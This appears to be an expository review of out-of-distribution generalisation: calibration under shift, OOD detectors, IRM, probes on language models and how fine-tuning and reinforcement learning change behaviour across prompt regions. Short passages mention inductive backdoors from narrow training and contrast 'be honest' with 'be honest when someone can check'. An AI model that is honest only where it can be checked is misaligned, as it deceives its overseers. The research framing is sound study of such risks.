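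Kang and colleagues report nearly the opposite for networks with many input numbers. They trained networks on eight data sets of images and text, and tested them on progressively less familiar inputs, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions usually moved towards the best constant prediction, which is the single output that would minimise the training loss if it were given for every input. For classifiers, this is the list of class frequencies. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the constants built into the network had more influence on its output. In the task with rewards, this made the networks abstain more often without any extra training. Exceptions to the pattern included images designed to fool the network.

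The two findings are compatible. Hein and colleagues' result applies to inputs that move ever further out in a straight line. Pixel values have limits, and a sketch of a dog doesn't lie far out in that sense. Rocha and colleagues expect divergence in networks that return unrestricted numbers and have no *normalisation* layers, which keep internal signals within bounds. They expect most image classifiers to drift towards a constant. Neither behaviour ensures a correct answer. For x², the best constant on [0, 1] is 1/3, which is off by 8.67 at x = 3, a larger error than the line's.

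Becoming more cautious on average doesn't keep a network calibrated. The usual fix is *temperature scaling*, which divides all of a classifier's scores by one number T, chosen on held-out data. This never changes which class ranks first. In the x² example, T = 8.8 would lower the probability at x = 3 to the correct 0.95, but it would also lower the probability at x = 1 from 0.997 to 0.66. Fitting T on [0, 1] also uses no information about x = 3.

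Researchers have known about this limitation since at least 2019, when Ovadia and colleagues reported it in a large comparison. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), the comparison found that repairs made after training fall short under shift, while ensembles (groups of separately trained networks) hold up better. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that calibration in that comparison got worse even where accuracy was partly preserved, and cites later work in which larger models with more pretraining tended to be better calibrated on shifted data.

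The newest results mostly agree. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured the *expected calibration error* of models that classify satellite images. This measure groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. For one model under heavy artificial cloud, the error was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped somewhat, and replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) studied programs that locate objects in three dimensions. On corrupted data, standard corrections barely helped, while versions that accounted for how familiar the input was did better.

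Some new training methods also seem to help. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports lower calibration error than most rival methods at every level of corruption on two sets of small photographs. It also reports good results for a language model fine-tuned on easy science questions and tested on other question sets. These results come from the method's own developers and cover only particular corruptions and question sets. An average over those is weak evidence about a shift that nobody tested.

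### Detectors that answer another question

A network's probabilities may help identify unfamiliar inputs, even if they can't be trusted on those inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) found that the highest class probability tends to be lower for such inputs, and proposed rejecting inputs where it is low. Other detectors reject inputs whose features lie far from those of the training data.

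The x² example shows how badly the first kind can fail. The learned function is least certain at x = 5/12, inside the training region. It is more confident at every x above 1 than anywhere on [0, 1]. A detector that rejects uncertain inputs would reject the middle of the training region first and accept every input from 1 to 3.

Li argues that this fault is general and that no adjustment of the scores can fix it. A classifier's uncertainty measures doubt about which known label is right, and feature distance measures how unusual the network's representation of an input is. Neither is the probability that the input came from another distribution. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence, because its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both.

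Li tested the argument on both kinds of detector. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and a feature-based detector separated dogs from the known classes with a score of 0.537, barely better than guessing. For networks trained on ImageNet, Li also fitted a linear classifier to features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, although the unfamiliar ones wouldn't be available to a real detector. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate familiar images from those in the harder unfamiliar data sets. Li then used unfamiliar images to choose which feature directions to compare. This raised the average detection score by over 10 percentage points, but the best choice for one data set made detection worse on others.

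The uncertainty-based detectors made errors on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The networks were uncertain about photographs from ImageNet itself that showed several objects, and the detectors separated these from unfamiliar images with a score of only about 0.6. The networks were about as confident on pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the classes, as on familiar images. Over 14 networks, detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. A language model with 96.3% accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another wrongly accepted over 90% of inputs from two other data sets.

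More data can even make some detectors worse. Bayesian methods measure how much the plausible versions of a model disagree. As familiar data accumulate, fewer versions remain plausible and their predictions converge, so disagreement no longer distinguishes unfamiliar inputs. Li observed this decline in an experiment with three classes. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for inputs like those in its training examples. One network was trained to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

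Li's argument shows that these detectors aren't guaranteed to work, but they may still be useful. Kang and colleagues' results give one reason why uncertainty often rises on unfamiliar inputs, even though nobody trained the networks to do this. Li also calls the linear classifier's errors "irreducible", which is too strong, since a classifier with a curved boundary might separate features that a linear one can't. On the hardest data set, the largest network Li tested still had an error of this kind above 5%, though the error fell slowly with scale.

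Later work has mostly supported the criticism. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks with the same architecture and different training, and found that a network's accuracy does not reliably predict how well 21 detectors work on it. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found that a classifier trained with examples of the unfamiliar inputs could identify them almost perfectly from a network's responses, while detectors without such examples did worse. Balachandran considers this result complementary to Li's argument, but also found that one detector had scored 0.326 on a set of documents simply because the "unfamiliar" class, memos, was in the training data. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the networks, the detector scored 0.911.

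The hardest recent test, in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), has a related complication. It uses 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that turned out to show none of its 1,000 classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb that was labelled "electric ray". With thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images, the best detector for ordinary classifiers still accepted 64.4% of these images, and every combination of model and detector tested accepted at least 51%. But these images came from the same collecting process as the familiar ones, so although they are out of distribution by meaning, they are in distribution by probability. The training images probably include similar mistakes. A detector that accepts these images may therefore be classifying them correctly by the distribution they came from.

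Li recommends deciding first whether the goal is to detect a shift or to work well despite it, since the two can conflict. When a hospital buys a new scanner, it wants its diagnostic program to give each patient the same diagnosis as before, but the better the program does this, the harder it is to detect the change of scanner from its predictions. Training can also create this conflict. In *outlier exposure*, a network is trained to be uncertain on a collection of unfamiliar images. Li found that this improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered pictures of the classes the network was trained on.

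## When outputs are representations

Unlike a classifier's answer about a photograph, the list of numbers it computes to reach that answer is neither right nor wrong on its own. Let Φ be an *encoder*, the part of a model that turns an input into such a list, called a representation, and let w be the readout that turns the representation into an answer. If we double every number in the representation and halve every weight of a linear readout, the answers stay the same, although almost every input now has a different representation.

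The same holds for any invertible change Ψ, as Arjovsky (2019) notes in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*:

w ∘ Φ = (w ∘ Ψ⁻¹) ∘ (Ψ ∘ Φ)

(Ψ ∘ Φ means applying Φ first, then Ψ.) Labels constrain only the answers, so they give no reason to prefer Φ to Ψ ∘ Φ, and there is no correct value to compare Φ(x) with. Distances don't help either, because two photographs that are close together under Φ may be far apart under Ψ ∘ Φ. An error of 0.2 in a representation therefore means nothing until someone chooses a scale.

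### Three meanings of generalising

Researchers who say a representation generalises can mean at least three things. Let P be the training distribution and Q a distribution whose inputs come from the shifted region.

*Readout transfer* means that a readout fitted on P still works under Q. For some small error ε,

R_Q(w ∘ Φ) ≤ ε, where w minimises R_P(w ∘ Φ)

A *stable relation* means that the same representation has the same label probabilities in both regions:

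p(y | Φ(x) = h) = q(y | Φ(x) = h) for every h that occurs under both P and Q

*Recovery* means that the representation contains the variables that produced the input. Suppose x = F(u), where u lists the position and size of an object and F draws the picture. Then

Φ(F(u)) = G(u) for all u in both regions

where G is a permitted change, such as a rotation of the coordinates. Some change has to be permitted because labels can't rule out Ψ. But G must be the same in both regions, since a readout fitted to one rotation can misread another.

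A small rotation may do little harm, however. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted linear readouts on four language models to recognise harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. The direction that separates unsafe from safe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°. On the requests used for fitting, the readouts' detection scores (where guessing gives 0.5) changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The cosine of 35° is 0.82, so the old and new directions still largely overlapped. The experiment changed the encoder but not the kind of input, so it provides little evidence about the shifted region.

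### Three encoders for one target

The three meanings are not equivalent, even when the target is x² and the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1]. Suppose the inputs in use are uniform on [2, 3], and consider three encoders.

The *squaring encoder* returns (x, x²). A linear readout with weights 0 and 1 fits the training data perfectly and is exact for every x.

The *capped encoder* returns x and the smaller of x² and 1. On [0, 1] it is identical to the squaring encoder, so the learner finds the same readout. But at x = 3 the model returns 1 instead of the correct answer, 9.

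The *wrap-around encoder* returns the fractional part of x, which is 0.5 for both 0.5 and 2.5. No linear readout of this number gives x² on [0, 1], so the readout squares it instead. The model is then exact on the training region except at x = 1. At x = 2.5 it returns 0.25, but the correct answer is 6.25.

| Encoder | Readout transfers | Relation is stable | Representation determines x |
|---|---|---|---|
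| Squaring | yes | no shared values | yes |
| Capped | no | no shared values | yes |
| Wrap-around | no | no | no |

The squaring and capped encoders both include x in their output, so no input in [2, 3] has the same representation as an input in [0, 1]. The definition based on a stable relation applies only to representations that the two intervals share, so both encoders meet it trivially. Both also recover x if any invertible change is allowed. Excluding the capped encoder would require a narrower rule, such as allowing only linear changes of (x, x²).

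The wrap-around encoder moves the boundary between the regions without removing the model's error. In the input space, [2, 3] is outside the training support. The encoder maps it onto [0, 1] with exactly the training distribution, so a detector that used only representations would flag nothing unusual. The model's error is still 4(x − 1), which rises from 4 to 8 across [2, 3] and averages 6.

An encoder can safely map two regions to the same representations if the target doesn't depend on which region an input came from. For example, an encoder that keeps only a number's units digit represents the numbers from 50 to 99 the same way as familiar numbers below 50. This is harmless if the target is "even", but not if it is "even and below 50".

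### Limits of matching representations

Many methods for domain adaptation train the encoder so that representations have the same distribution in training and in use. The wrap-around encoder achieves this perfectly. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Covariate-Alignment and Concept-Alignment*, give a bound with a term for what matching leaves out. Let l_P and l_Q be the best readouts under each distribution, and let d be a loss that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, such as the absolute difference. If we measure each risk against the best readout for that distribution, then

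R_Q(w) ≤ R_P(w) + ∫ |q(h) − p(h)| · d(w(h), l_Q(h)) dh + ∫ p(h) · d(l_P(h), l_Q(h)) dh

For the wrap-around encoder, the training error is zero. The first integral is also zero, because the two distributions of h are identical. But l_P(h) = h² and l_Q(h) = (h + 2)², so the last integral is the average of 4h + 4 over [0, 1], which is 6. The whole error comes from the disagreement between the best readouts. As with λ in the Ben-David bound, nobody can estimate this disagreement without labels for inputs seen in use.

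Unlike λ, this term compares the best readouts directly. Nguyen and colleagues argue that one can therefore reduce it across several labelled training domains while also matching the representations. On two data sets of coloured digits, their combined methods did at least as well as six others. But an unseen domain may still have a different best readout from the training domains.

Matching can even force errors when label frequencies change. Suppose half the training photographs show cows, but 90% of those in use do. If the representations have the same distribution in both settings, the model must answer "cow" equally often in both. A model that answers "cow" half the time is wrong on at least 40% of the photographs in use, and one that does so 90% of the time is wrong on at least 40% of the training photographs. For any share in between, the two error rates add up to at least 40%.

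Arjovsky gives a numerical case in which the useful feature itself shifts. There are two training *environments*, which are sources of data with different distributions, such as two hospitals. In each of them,

x₁ = μ + noise, y = x₁ + noise, x₂ = βy + noise

where every noise term is an independent standard normal number. The first environment has μ = 1 and β = 10, and the second has μ = 2 and β = 20. The feature x₁ predicts y in the same way in both, but its mean differs. Arjovsky concludes that an encoder whose output has the same distribution in every environment must be constant, and so useless for prediction.

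That is not quite right for these two environments, because x₂ − 30x₁ isn't constant and has the same normal distribution in both, with mean −20 and variance 501. But its correlation with y reverses, from −0.32 in the first environment to +0.32 in the second, so matching has preserved a feature that is arguably worse than a constant.

### Invariant risk minimisation

The relation between x₁ and y is stable, so one could look for that property instead. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky developed with several colleagues, looks for an encoder on which the same readout is best in every training environment. It minimises

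Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w minimising R_e(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all readouts w̄, for every environment e

In the example, the best linear readout weight for x₁ is 1 in both environments. The best weight for x₂ is about 0.100 in the first and 0.050 in the second, so IRM excludes x₂. Ordinary training would select x₂ because its mean squared error, with a separate weight for each environment, is at most about 0.01 in each, compared with 1 for x₁. But if β became −10 in use, a weight of 0.100 would give predictions with the wrong sign.

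Solving this problem directly is hard, since each change to the encoder changes the best readout in every environment. The practical version uses the fact that representations have no correct value. As any change in the readout can be absorbed into the encoder, Arjovsky fixes the readout at the number 1 and minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + c · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The slope measures whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in that environment. It is zero if 1 is already the best multiplier. The constant c sets how much stability matters compared with accuracy.

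Arjovsky tested this on a version of Colored MNIST with noisier labels. The task is to say whether a digit is below 5, but a quarter of the labels are flipped, so a classifier that read every digit correctly would score 75%. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
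| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM got most of the benefit of removing the colour without anyone specifying that colour was the problem. But the test contains no new combinations of digit and colour, so it doesn't involve a shifted region in that sense.

Theory also requires the training environments to differ in enough ways. For d input features and an encoder of rank r (one that keeps r independent directions), Arjovsky's linear theorem requires about d − r + d/r environments before stability in training implies stability in use. With d = 100 and r = 10, that is 100 environments. A nonlinear version requires roughly the number of adjustable parameters divided by the size of the representation, so a network with a million parameters and a 100-feature representation would need about 10,000 environments.

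Two environments are enough in a more specific model that covers the coloured digits. In this model, a hidden cause (the digit) determines the label up to noise, the label determines an effect (the colour) up to noise, and the input is an invertible function of cause and effect. Arjovsky proves that for almost any two levels of noise in the colour, every encoder with a stable relation discards the colour. The theorem also states that the most accurate such encoder recovers the cause up to an invertible change. This second claim is too strong when the cause has more values than the label, because an encoder can then predict the label equally well without recovering every detail of the cause. For example, an encoder that reports only whether the digit is below 5 predicts the label as well as one that identifies the digit, but it can't distinguish a 7 from an 8.

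### When there is nothing to match

The best readout at a representation h is the average label of the inputs that produce h. Arjovsky points out that this average is defined only on the support of the representation. If two environments produce representations with no values in common, their best readouts are never defined at the same h, so they can't be compared.

Suppose we now have labelled training data from both [0, 1] and [2, 3]. With the capped encoder, the representations from the two intervals never coincide. If the readout can be any function, we can join the best readout for [0, 1] to the best one for [2, 3], and the result is optimal in both environments. IRM's condition then excludes nothing, and the joined readout could return any value at x = 5.

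Requiring a linear readout changes this. On [0, 1], the best linear readout for the capped encoder returns the encoder's second number. On [2, 3], that number is always 1, and the best linear readout is 5x − 37/6. No single linear readout is best in both environments, so the capped encoder does not satisfy IRM. The squaring encoder does, because its second number is the exact answer in both environments. The wrap-around encoder fails even without the linearity requirement, because 0.5 and 2.5 have the same representation but different labels.

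Linearity makes the comparison possible because a linear function fitted on one part of the representation space is also defined on every other part. But its values where there is no data are assumptions. If the target stayed at 9 for every x above 3, the squaring encoder would pass the same test on [0, 1] and [2, 3] and then return 25 at x = 5. Arjovsky hopes that other structural assumptions, such as how complex things are built from simple parts, could fit real problems better. Another possible remedy is to push the representations of different environments onto a common support, but doing so too strongly brings back the problems of matching.

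### Probes on language models

Experiments on readout transfer often use a trained network as the encoder and a *probe* as the readout. A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers fit to the network's internal activations. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes, each on 1,800 examples, to predict how reliable a language model's answers are. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

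They scored each probe by rejecting the answers it rated least reliable and measuring how much the average quality of the rest improved. A score of 1 means the probe ordered the answers perfectly, and 0 means its ordering was no better than random. The table shows Llama's results on three data sets of short-answer questions, with small neural networks as the probes.

| Training data for the probe | Middle layer | Final layer |
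|---|---|---|
| The same data set | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Nine other data sets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other question-answering data set | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Three summarisation data sets | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One summarisation data set | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Using the probability that Llama gave to its own answer scored 0.57 with no training. A held-out test on the same data set would favour the middle-layer probe, but the probe did worse than this method in all four shifted settings. In a smaller version of the test with a different training task, quadrupling the training data raised the middle-layer score only from 0.30 to 0.32.

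Linear probes fitted by gradient descent did about as well under shift as the neural networks. Averaged over both language models and three data sets, these probes scored 0.52 on familiar data and 0.26 after training on a different task, compared with 0.58 and 0.25 for the networks. Linear probes fitted with the exact least-squares formula scored 0.39 and 0.05, so transfer can fail because of the fitting method as well as the representation.

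Stacey and colleagues also found that linear probes can perform well when trained and tested on each data set separately. They infer that the activations still contain the information, but that its relation to correctness appears to change between data sets. The capped encoder suggests another possibility, that the relation stays the same and the old readout fails because it has to extrapolate. Refitting the encoder's linear readout on [2, 3] reduces the largest error to 1/6, even though no representation has changed its label. Refitting alone can't distinguish this case from a changed relation, so one would also have to find inputs from two data sets with nearly the same activations and compare their labels.

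The size of the drop also depends on the measure of correctness. When another language model graded the answers, the middle-layer probe fell from 0.68 on familiar data to 0.45 after training on one summarisation data set, a smaller loss than in the table. When the probe trained on the nine other data sets, its score for longer answers fell from 0.32 to 0.03 with the original measure and from 0.33 to 0.14 with the grader. The settings differ in length, topic and difficulty, so it isn't possible to tell from this experiment which of these causes the loss.

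*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a relation can change. It studied directions in the activations that correlate with whether a statement is factual. Information that the model represented as factual at the start of a conversation could be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The representation of generic facts unrelated to the conversation mostly stayed the same. A probe fitted on isolated statements could therefore reverse its classification of a statement merely because a conversation came before it.

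In other cases, the probe has probably learned the wrong feature. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes for truth failed on negated statements. The probes may have used a feature that correlated with truth in their training data, as age correlated with disease in the blood test. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) suspects the same of probes that grade the writing of language learners. Their agreement with the correct grades averaged 0.587 (1 is perfect) on familiar collections of texts and dropped by 37.9% on others. These probes probably relied on the language and topic of each text.

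The choice of layer to probe matters for images too. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) fitted linear probes to every layer of an image model with 86 million parameters. The final layer did well on data close to the model's original training images, while the middle layers became more useful as the shift grew. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) also attributes the final layers' weaker results to the mismatch between the original and new images. However, these probes were trained on the new images, so the experiments measure how much usable information remains, not whether a readout trained on the original images would still work. The first paper also ranked the shifts by the accuracy of a retrained model, which may partly measure how hard the images are.

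### Circuits

Other researchers compare the computation itself. A *circuit* is a small set of a network's units and connections that accounts for the network's behaviour on a task or class. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) extracted a circuit for each class in each of several image styles. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes.

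They tested 48 image classifiers, covering four architectures, four training methods (including IRM) and three kinds of regularisation. The images were photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Each classifier was trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, and the circuit score used only the training styles. The score's rank correlation with test accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.73 for held-out accuracy on the training styles and 0.58, 0.23 and 0.14 for three measures that compare activations. On two larger image collections, the circuit score's correlations were 0.82 and 0.79. Another circuit method, which also used unlabelled images from the test style, had a correlation of 0.98 on the first collection.

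Banerjee and colleagues argue that activation measures fail because two networks can compute the same function through different circuits. This argument applies only if the networks agree on the training styles but differ elsewhere. Two networks that agreed on every input would have the same accuracy everywhere, so a measure that ranked one above the other would be wrong. They also assume that the circuit score is linked to accuracy, which they checked on these classifiers but did not prove. That link can fail, as in the wrap-around encoder, which follows the same steps for 2.5 as for 0.5 but gets only one of them right.

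*Certified Circuits* (2026) compared circuits found on ImageNet with those found on shifted sets of images. It measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. A method that leaves out units with unstable roles generally produced more consistent circuits than the standard methods. The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of semantically anomalous images, where the overlap varied widely between classes for both kinds of method.

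## Where the regions lie for language models

ImageNet's images and class list are public, so researchers can use them to debate which pictures lie outside the dataset. Language models are trained on much of the web, and often only the developer knows which parts.

A language model's input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for each possible next token. Each position in a training document gives one labelled example, with the text so far as the input and the next token as the label. S therefore contains the opening stretches of all the training documents. T contains the opening stretches of other documents that the same process could have produced, and O contains every other sequence.

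### New strings and possible strings

A one-word prompt like "hello" is almost certainly in S, but long prompts rarely are. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains at most 10 trillion different 20-token passages, because only one can start at each token. If only ten tokens were plausible at each position, there would be 10^20 plausible passages, so at most one in ten million of them could occur in the corpus. Some passages, such as famous quotations, recur often, but most long prompts are new as strings, just as most floor areas are new as exact numbers. Newness alone is therefore little evidence of whether a prompt is hard.

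The boundary between T and O depends on what we take the process to be. If it picks documents at random from the finished corpus, its support is S, T is empty, and every new prompt is in O. If the process is people typing, any key can follow any other with some small probability, so every sequence has positive probability and O is empty, as with camera noise. When people call a prompt out of distribution, they usually mean something between these extremes, which a test for zero probability can't capture. The model's own probabilities don't help either, because its softmax gives every token, and therefore every sequence, a probability above zero.

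With the numbers from 0 to 99, further draws would eventually have separated T from O. This isn't possible with the web, because nobody can draw a second web from the process that produced the first, and that process will have changed by the time next year's pages are written.

### One prompt and several training distributions

Developers train language models in stages. *Pretraining* teaches the model to predict the next token of ordinary text. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains it on example requests paired with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates answers, each answer gets a score called a *reward*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

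Each stage has its own distribution. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, therefore define "out of distribution" separately for each stage k. One version of their definition applies the label when

p_k(x) < τ_k

where p_k is the distribution for that stage and τ_k is a threshold. With three stages, a prompt can be inside or outside in eight combinations. Their example is a coding request in an unusual format, which may be familiar from pretraining but not from fine-tuning. If the model then fails, the likely cause is that it didn't follow the instruction, and more facts about programming wouldn't help.

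A prompt counts as out of distribution overall if it is out of distribution for any stage that matters to the task, and somebody has to decide which stages matter. A probability threshold can also reject a passage only because it is long. If each token has a probability of 1/10 given the text before it, a passage of 20 tokens has a probability of 10^−20 and one of 40 tokens has a probability of 10^−40, so a threshold between the two would reject only the longer passage.

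Wang and colleagues call a training stage's distribution *fully observable* if a representative sample is available, *partially observable* if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative part, and *unobservable* if there is no sample. Pretraining data often falls into the last two groups, so detectors that need training samples cannot be used. In reinforcement learning, the inputs also include the tokens the model has already generated in its answer, so the training distribution changes as the model changes, and a familiar prompt can lead to an unfamiliar sequence halfway through the answer.

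### Surprise and distance

A natural way to do without the training data is to measure how well the model predicts a text. *Perplexity* does this for a text of n tokens while correcting for length:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity is calculated from the average loss per token, so a passage of 20 tokens and one of 40 can both have a perplexity of 10. Defining "out of distribution" as "high perplexity" is circular. High perplexity means that the model predicts the text badly, so the definition guarantees that the model predicts badly outside the boundary. Testing whether perplexity forecasts something else, such as wrong answers to questions, avoids this problem because the test could show that perplexity is not useful.

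A text's perplexity also does not always reflect how unfamiliar the text is to the model. If each digit is one token, a page of random digits has a perplexity of about 10 even for a perfect model that has seen millions of such pages. A page that repeats one word a thousand times has a perplexity close to 1, even if the training data contains nothing like it.

A single boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution prompts also doesn't show how a prompt differs from the training data. Suppose the fine-tuning examples are cooking questions in English, each either one or five paragraphs long. A three-paragraph question is new, but its length falls between those of the examples. A ten-paragraph question is longer than any example but otherwise ordinary, while a tax question in Thai is unfamiliar in both topic and language. A developer who knew which differences mattered could add examples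 to fill the gap in length, extend the range or cover more topics.

Text has no agreed list of dimensions. The coordinates of a model's internal vectors have no fixed meaning, and the abstract properties people care about have versions that are hard to tell apart. For example, "be honest" and "be honest when someone can check" give the same answers on every training example that someone could check.

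A prompt's distance in meaning from the fine-tuning data seems to matter. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that when models were fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations, the resulting ideological shift became weaker as questions moved further from the training topics, but still affected other tasks. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* found that training on a very narrow set of examples can change behaviour far outside it, in ways that are hard to predict from the examples. Distance from the fine-tuning data is therefore not a reliable sign that fine-tuning hasn't changed the answer.

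### Typos in a corpus that has none

When a language model's training corpus is unknown, researchers can instead train a small model on a known one. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no typos. They trained a 25-million-parameter model to process the stories one character at a time, then put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words in new stories. Almost all typo-filled stories should lie outside the support, although a typo can turn one ordinary word into another, such as "cat" into "car".

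They measured the effect inside the model with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a small number of features. Stories with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features in the sixth layer than clean stories did, and the increase was close to linear in the share of words with typos.

Suresh and colleagues combine this with the autoencoder's rebuilding error in an *energy score*:

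score = error / s + Σ zᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here s is the median error on the training data, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature is active in training. A feature active 1% of the time has a weight of about 4.6, while one active half the time has a weight of zero. Like perplexity, the score depends on a trained model, so it would be circular as a definition. But it also predicted fine-tuning results. Fine-tuning the small model on typo-filled stories with scores in the top 30% led to a final loss more than 3% lower than fine-tuning it on those in the bottom tenth.

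They also put typos into MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and tested larger models.

| Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

These large drops are weak evidence about the shifted region. The web is full of typos, so misspelt questions are almost certainly inside the support of these models' pretraining data. A typo in a name or formula can also remove information needed to answer a question, so even an ideal reader would do worse. The error also did not grow steadily with the number of typos. GPT-4o mini lost about 7 points when 5% of words had typos, and only about 6 more when the share rose to 75%.

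### Prompts from other months, users and places

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied unintentional changes in user prompts. They took the English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between people and OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They divided the prompts by month, by location and by user group (based on how early people joined and how much they wrote). This gave 192 pairs, each with a training set and a shifted test set.

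For each pair, they fine-tuned one model on the original training set and another on data from the shifted setting, then had GPT-4o compare the two models' answers to the same 100 prompts. They repeated this with three base models. The model trained on the original set lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the shift was between user groups.

A loss rate of 73% means that a model lost 73% of its comparisons, not that its performance fell by 73%. In one example, a model trained on months 0 to 3 was compared with one trained on months 0 to 7, using prompts from month 7. It lost 53% of the comparisons and tied 15%. Two equally good models with that many ties would each lose 42.5%, so the missing months raised its loss rate by about 10 points.

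The result for user groups is harder to dismiss. The eight groups give 56 pairs, counting both directions. If one group simply had better training answers, its model would win in one direction and lose in the other, so better answers couldn't produce an average of 88%. But repetition might explain some of the result. If heavy users send nearly the same prompt many times, the rival has seen prompts very similar to the test prompts, even though Seegmiller and Preum removed any overlap.

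They also measured the shifts with *MAUVE*, a score that compares two collections of texts and is closer to 0 when they differ more. The average was 0.54 between months and 0.05 between locations. These figures compare whole distributions, so they don't show whether any particular prompt from Tokyo lies outside the support of prompts from California. They also concern only fine-tuning. All the base models had already been pretrained on data where similar prompts may have been common.

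### The same model as probabilities and as conduct

We can evaluate a language model's output as a probability distribution over next tokens, using log loss, or as behavior, by asking whether the answer was right, helpful or harmful. The choice can change how large the error appears in a region. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.51 and another 0.49, it will still produce the first answer every time at *temperature zero*, a setting that always picks the most probable token.

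This affected the results of Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. A *policy* is a rule for producing answers, and they built a model that behaves like a random choice between several of them:

π(y|x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · πᵢ(y|x)

The weight wᵢ is the probability that policy i produces the answer. They asked what reinforcement learning does to the weights if the policies themselves stay fixed. Let rᵢ be the average reward of policy i on the training prompts, and let R be the average over all the policies. If each weight comes from a score ηᵢ through a softmax, gradient ascent changes the score at the rate

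wᵢ · (rᵢ − R)

Policies with less than the highest reward eventually lose all their weight. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the logarithm of the ratio wᵢ/wⱼ changes at the rate (wᵢ − wⱼ) · (r* − R), where r* is that reward. The policy that started with more weight therefore keeps gaining weight relative to the other. These formulas don't depend on what a policy does outside the training prompts.

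Barzdukas and colleagues took multiple-choice science questions and put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each. A policy called Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and a policy called Bob does the reverse. Each policy begins its response with its name. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on 1,500 transcripts split evenly between the two policies, until it used each name about half the time. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 480 questions with label A, rewarding correct answers.

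The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on the same questions rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. Training under label B had the opposite effect. Doubling the probability of Alice should double accuracy under label A, and it did in preliminary tests with random sampling, from 30% to 60%. The main figures came from tests at temperature zero, which turned small imbalances between Alice and Bob into fixed choices.

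The same pattern appeared with three other models, and when two different question collections replaced the labels. But the researchers had trained in the conditional behaviour themselves. Half of the 1,500 fine-tuning transcripts carried label B, so prompts with that label were in-distribution for fine-tuning and out-of-distribution only for reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a rise in reward on one region can come with a collapse on another. Barzdukas and colleagues accept that it isn't meant to resemble the failures that ordinary training produces.

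### Training that fits two behaviours

Training on one region can also change behaviour elsewhere, even when the training examples are consistent with the old behaviour. In experiments on a large Qwen model, each prompt had a tag naming the language for the answer, and at first the model followed it. Further training used only prompts tagged "English", with English answers from another model. These examples fit both "follow the tag" and "always answer in English". Afterwards the model answered in English even when the tag was "Spanish".

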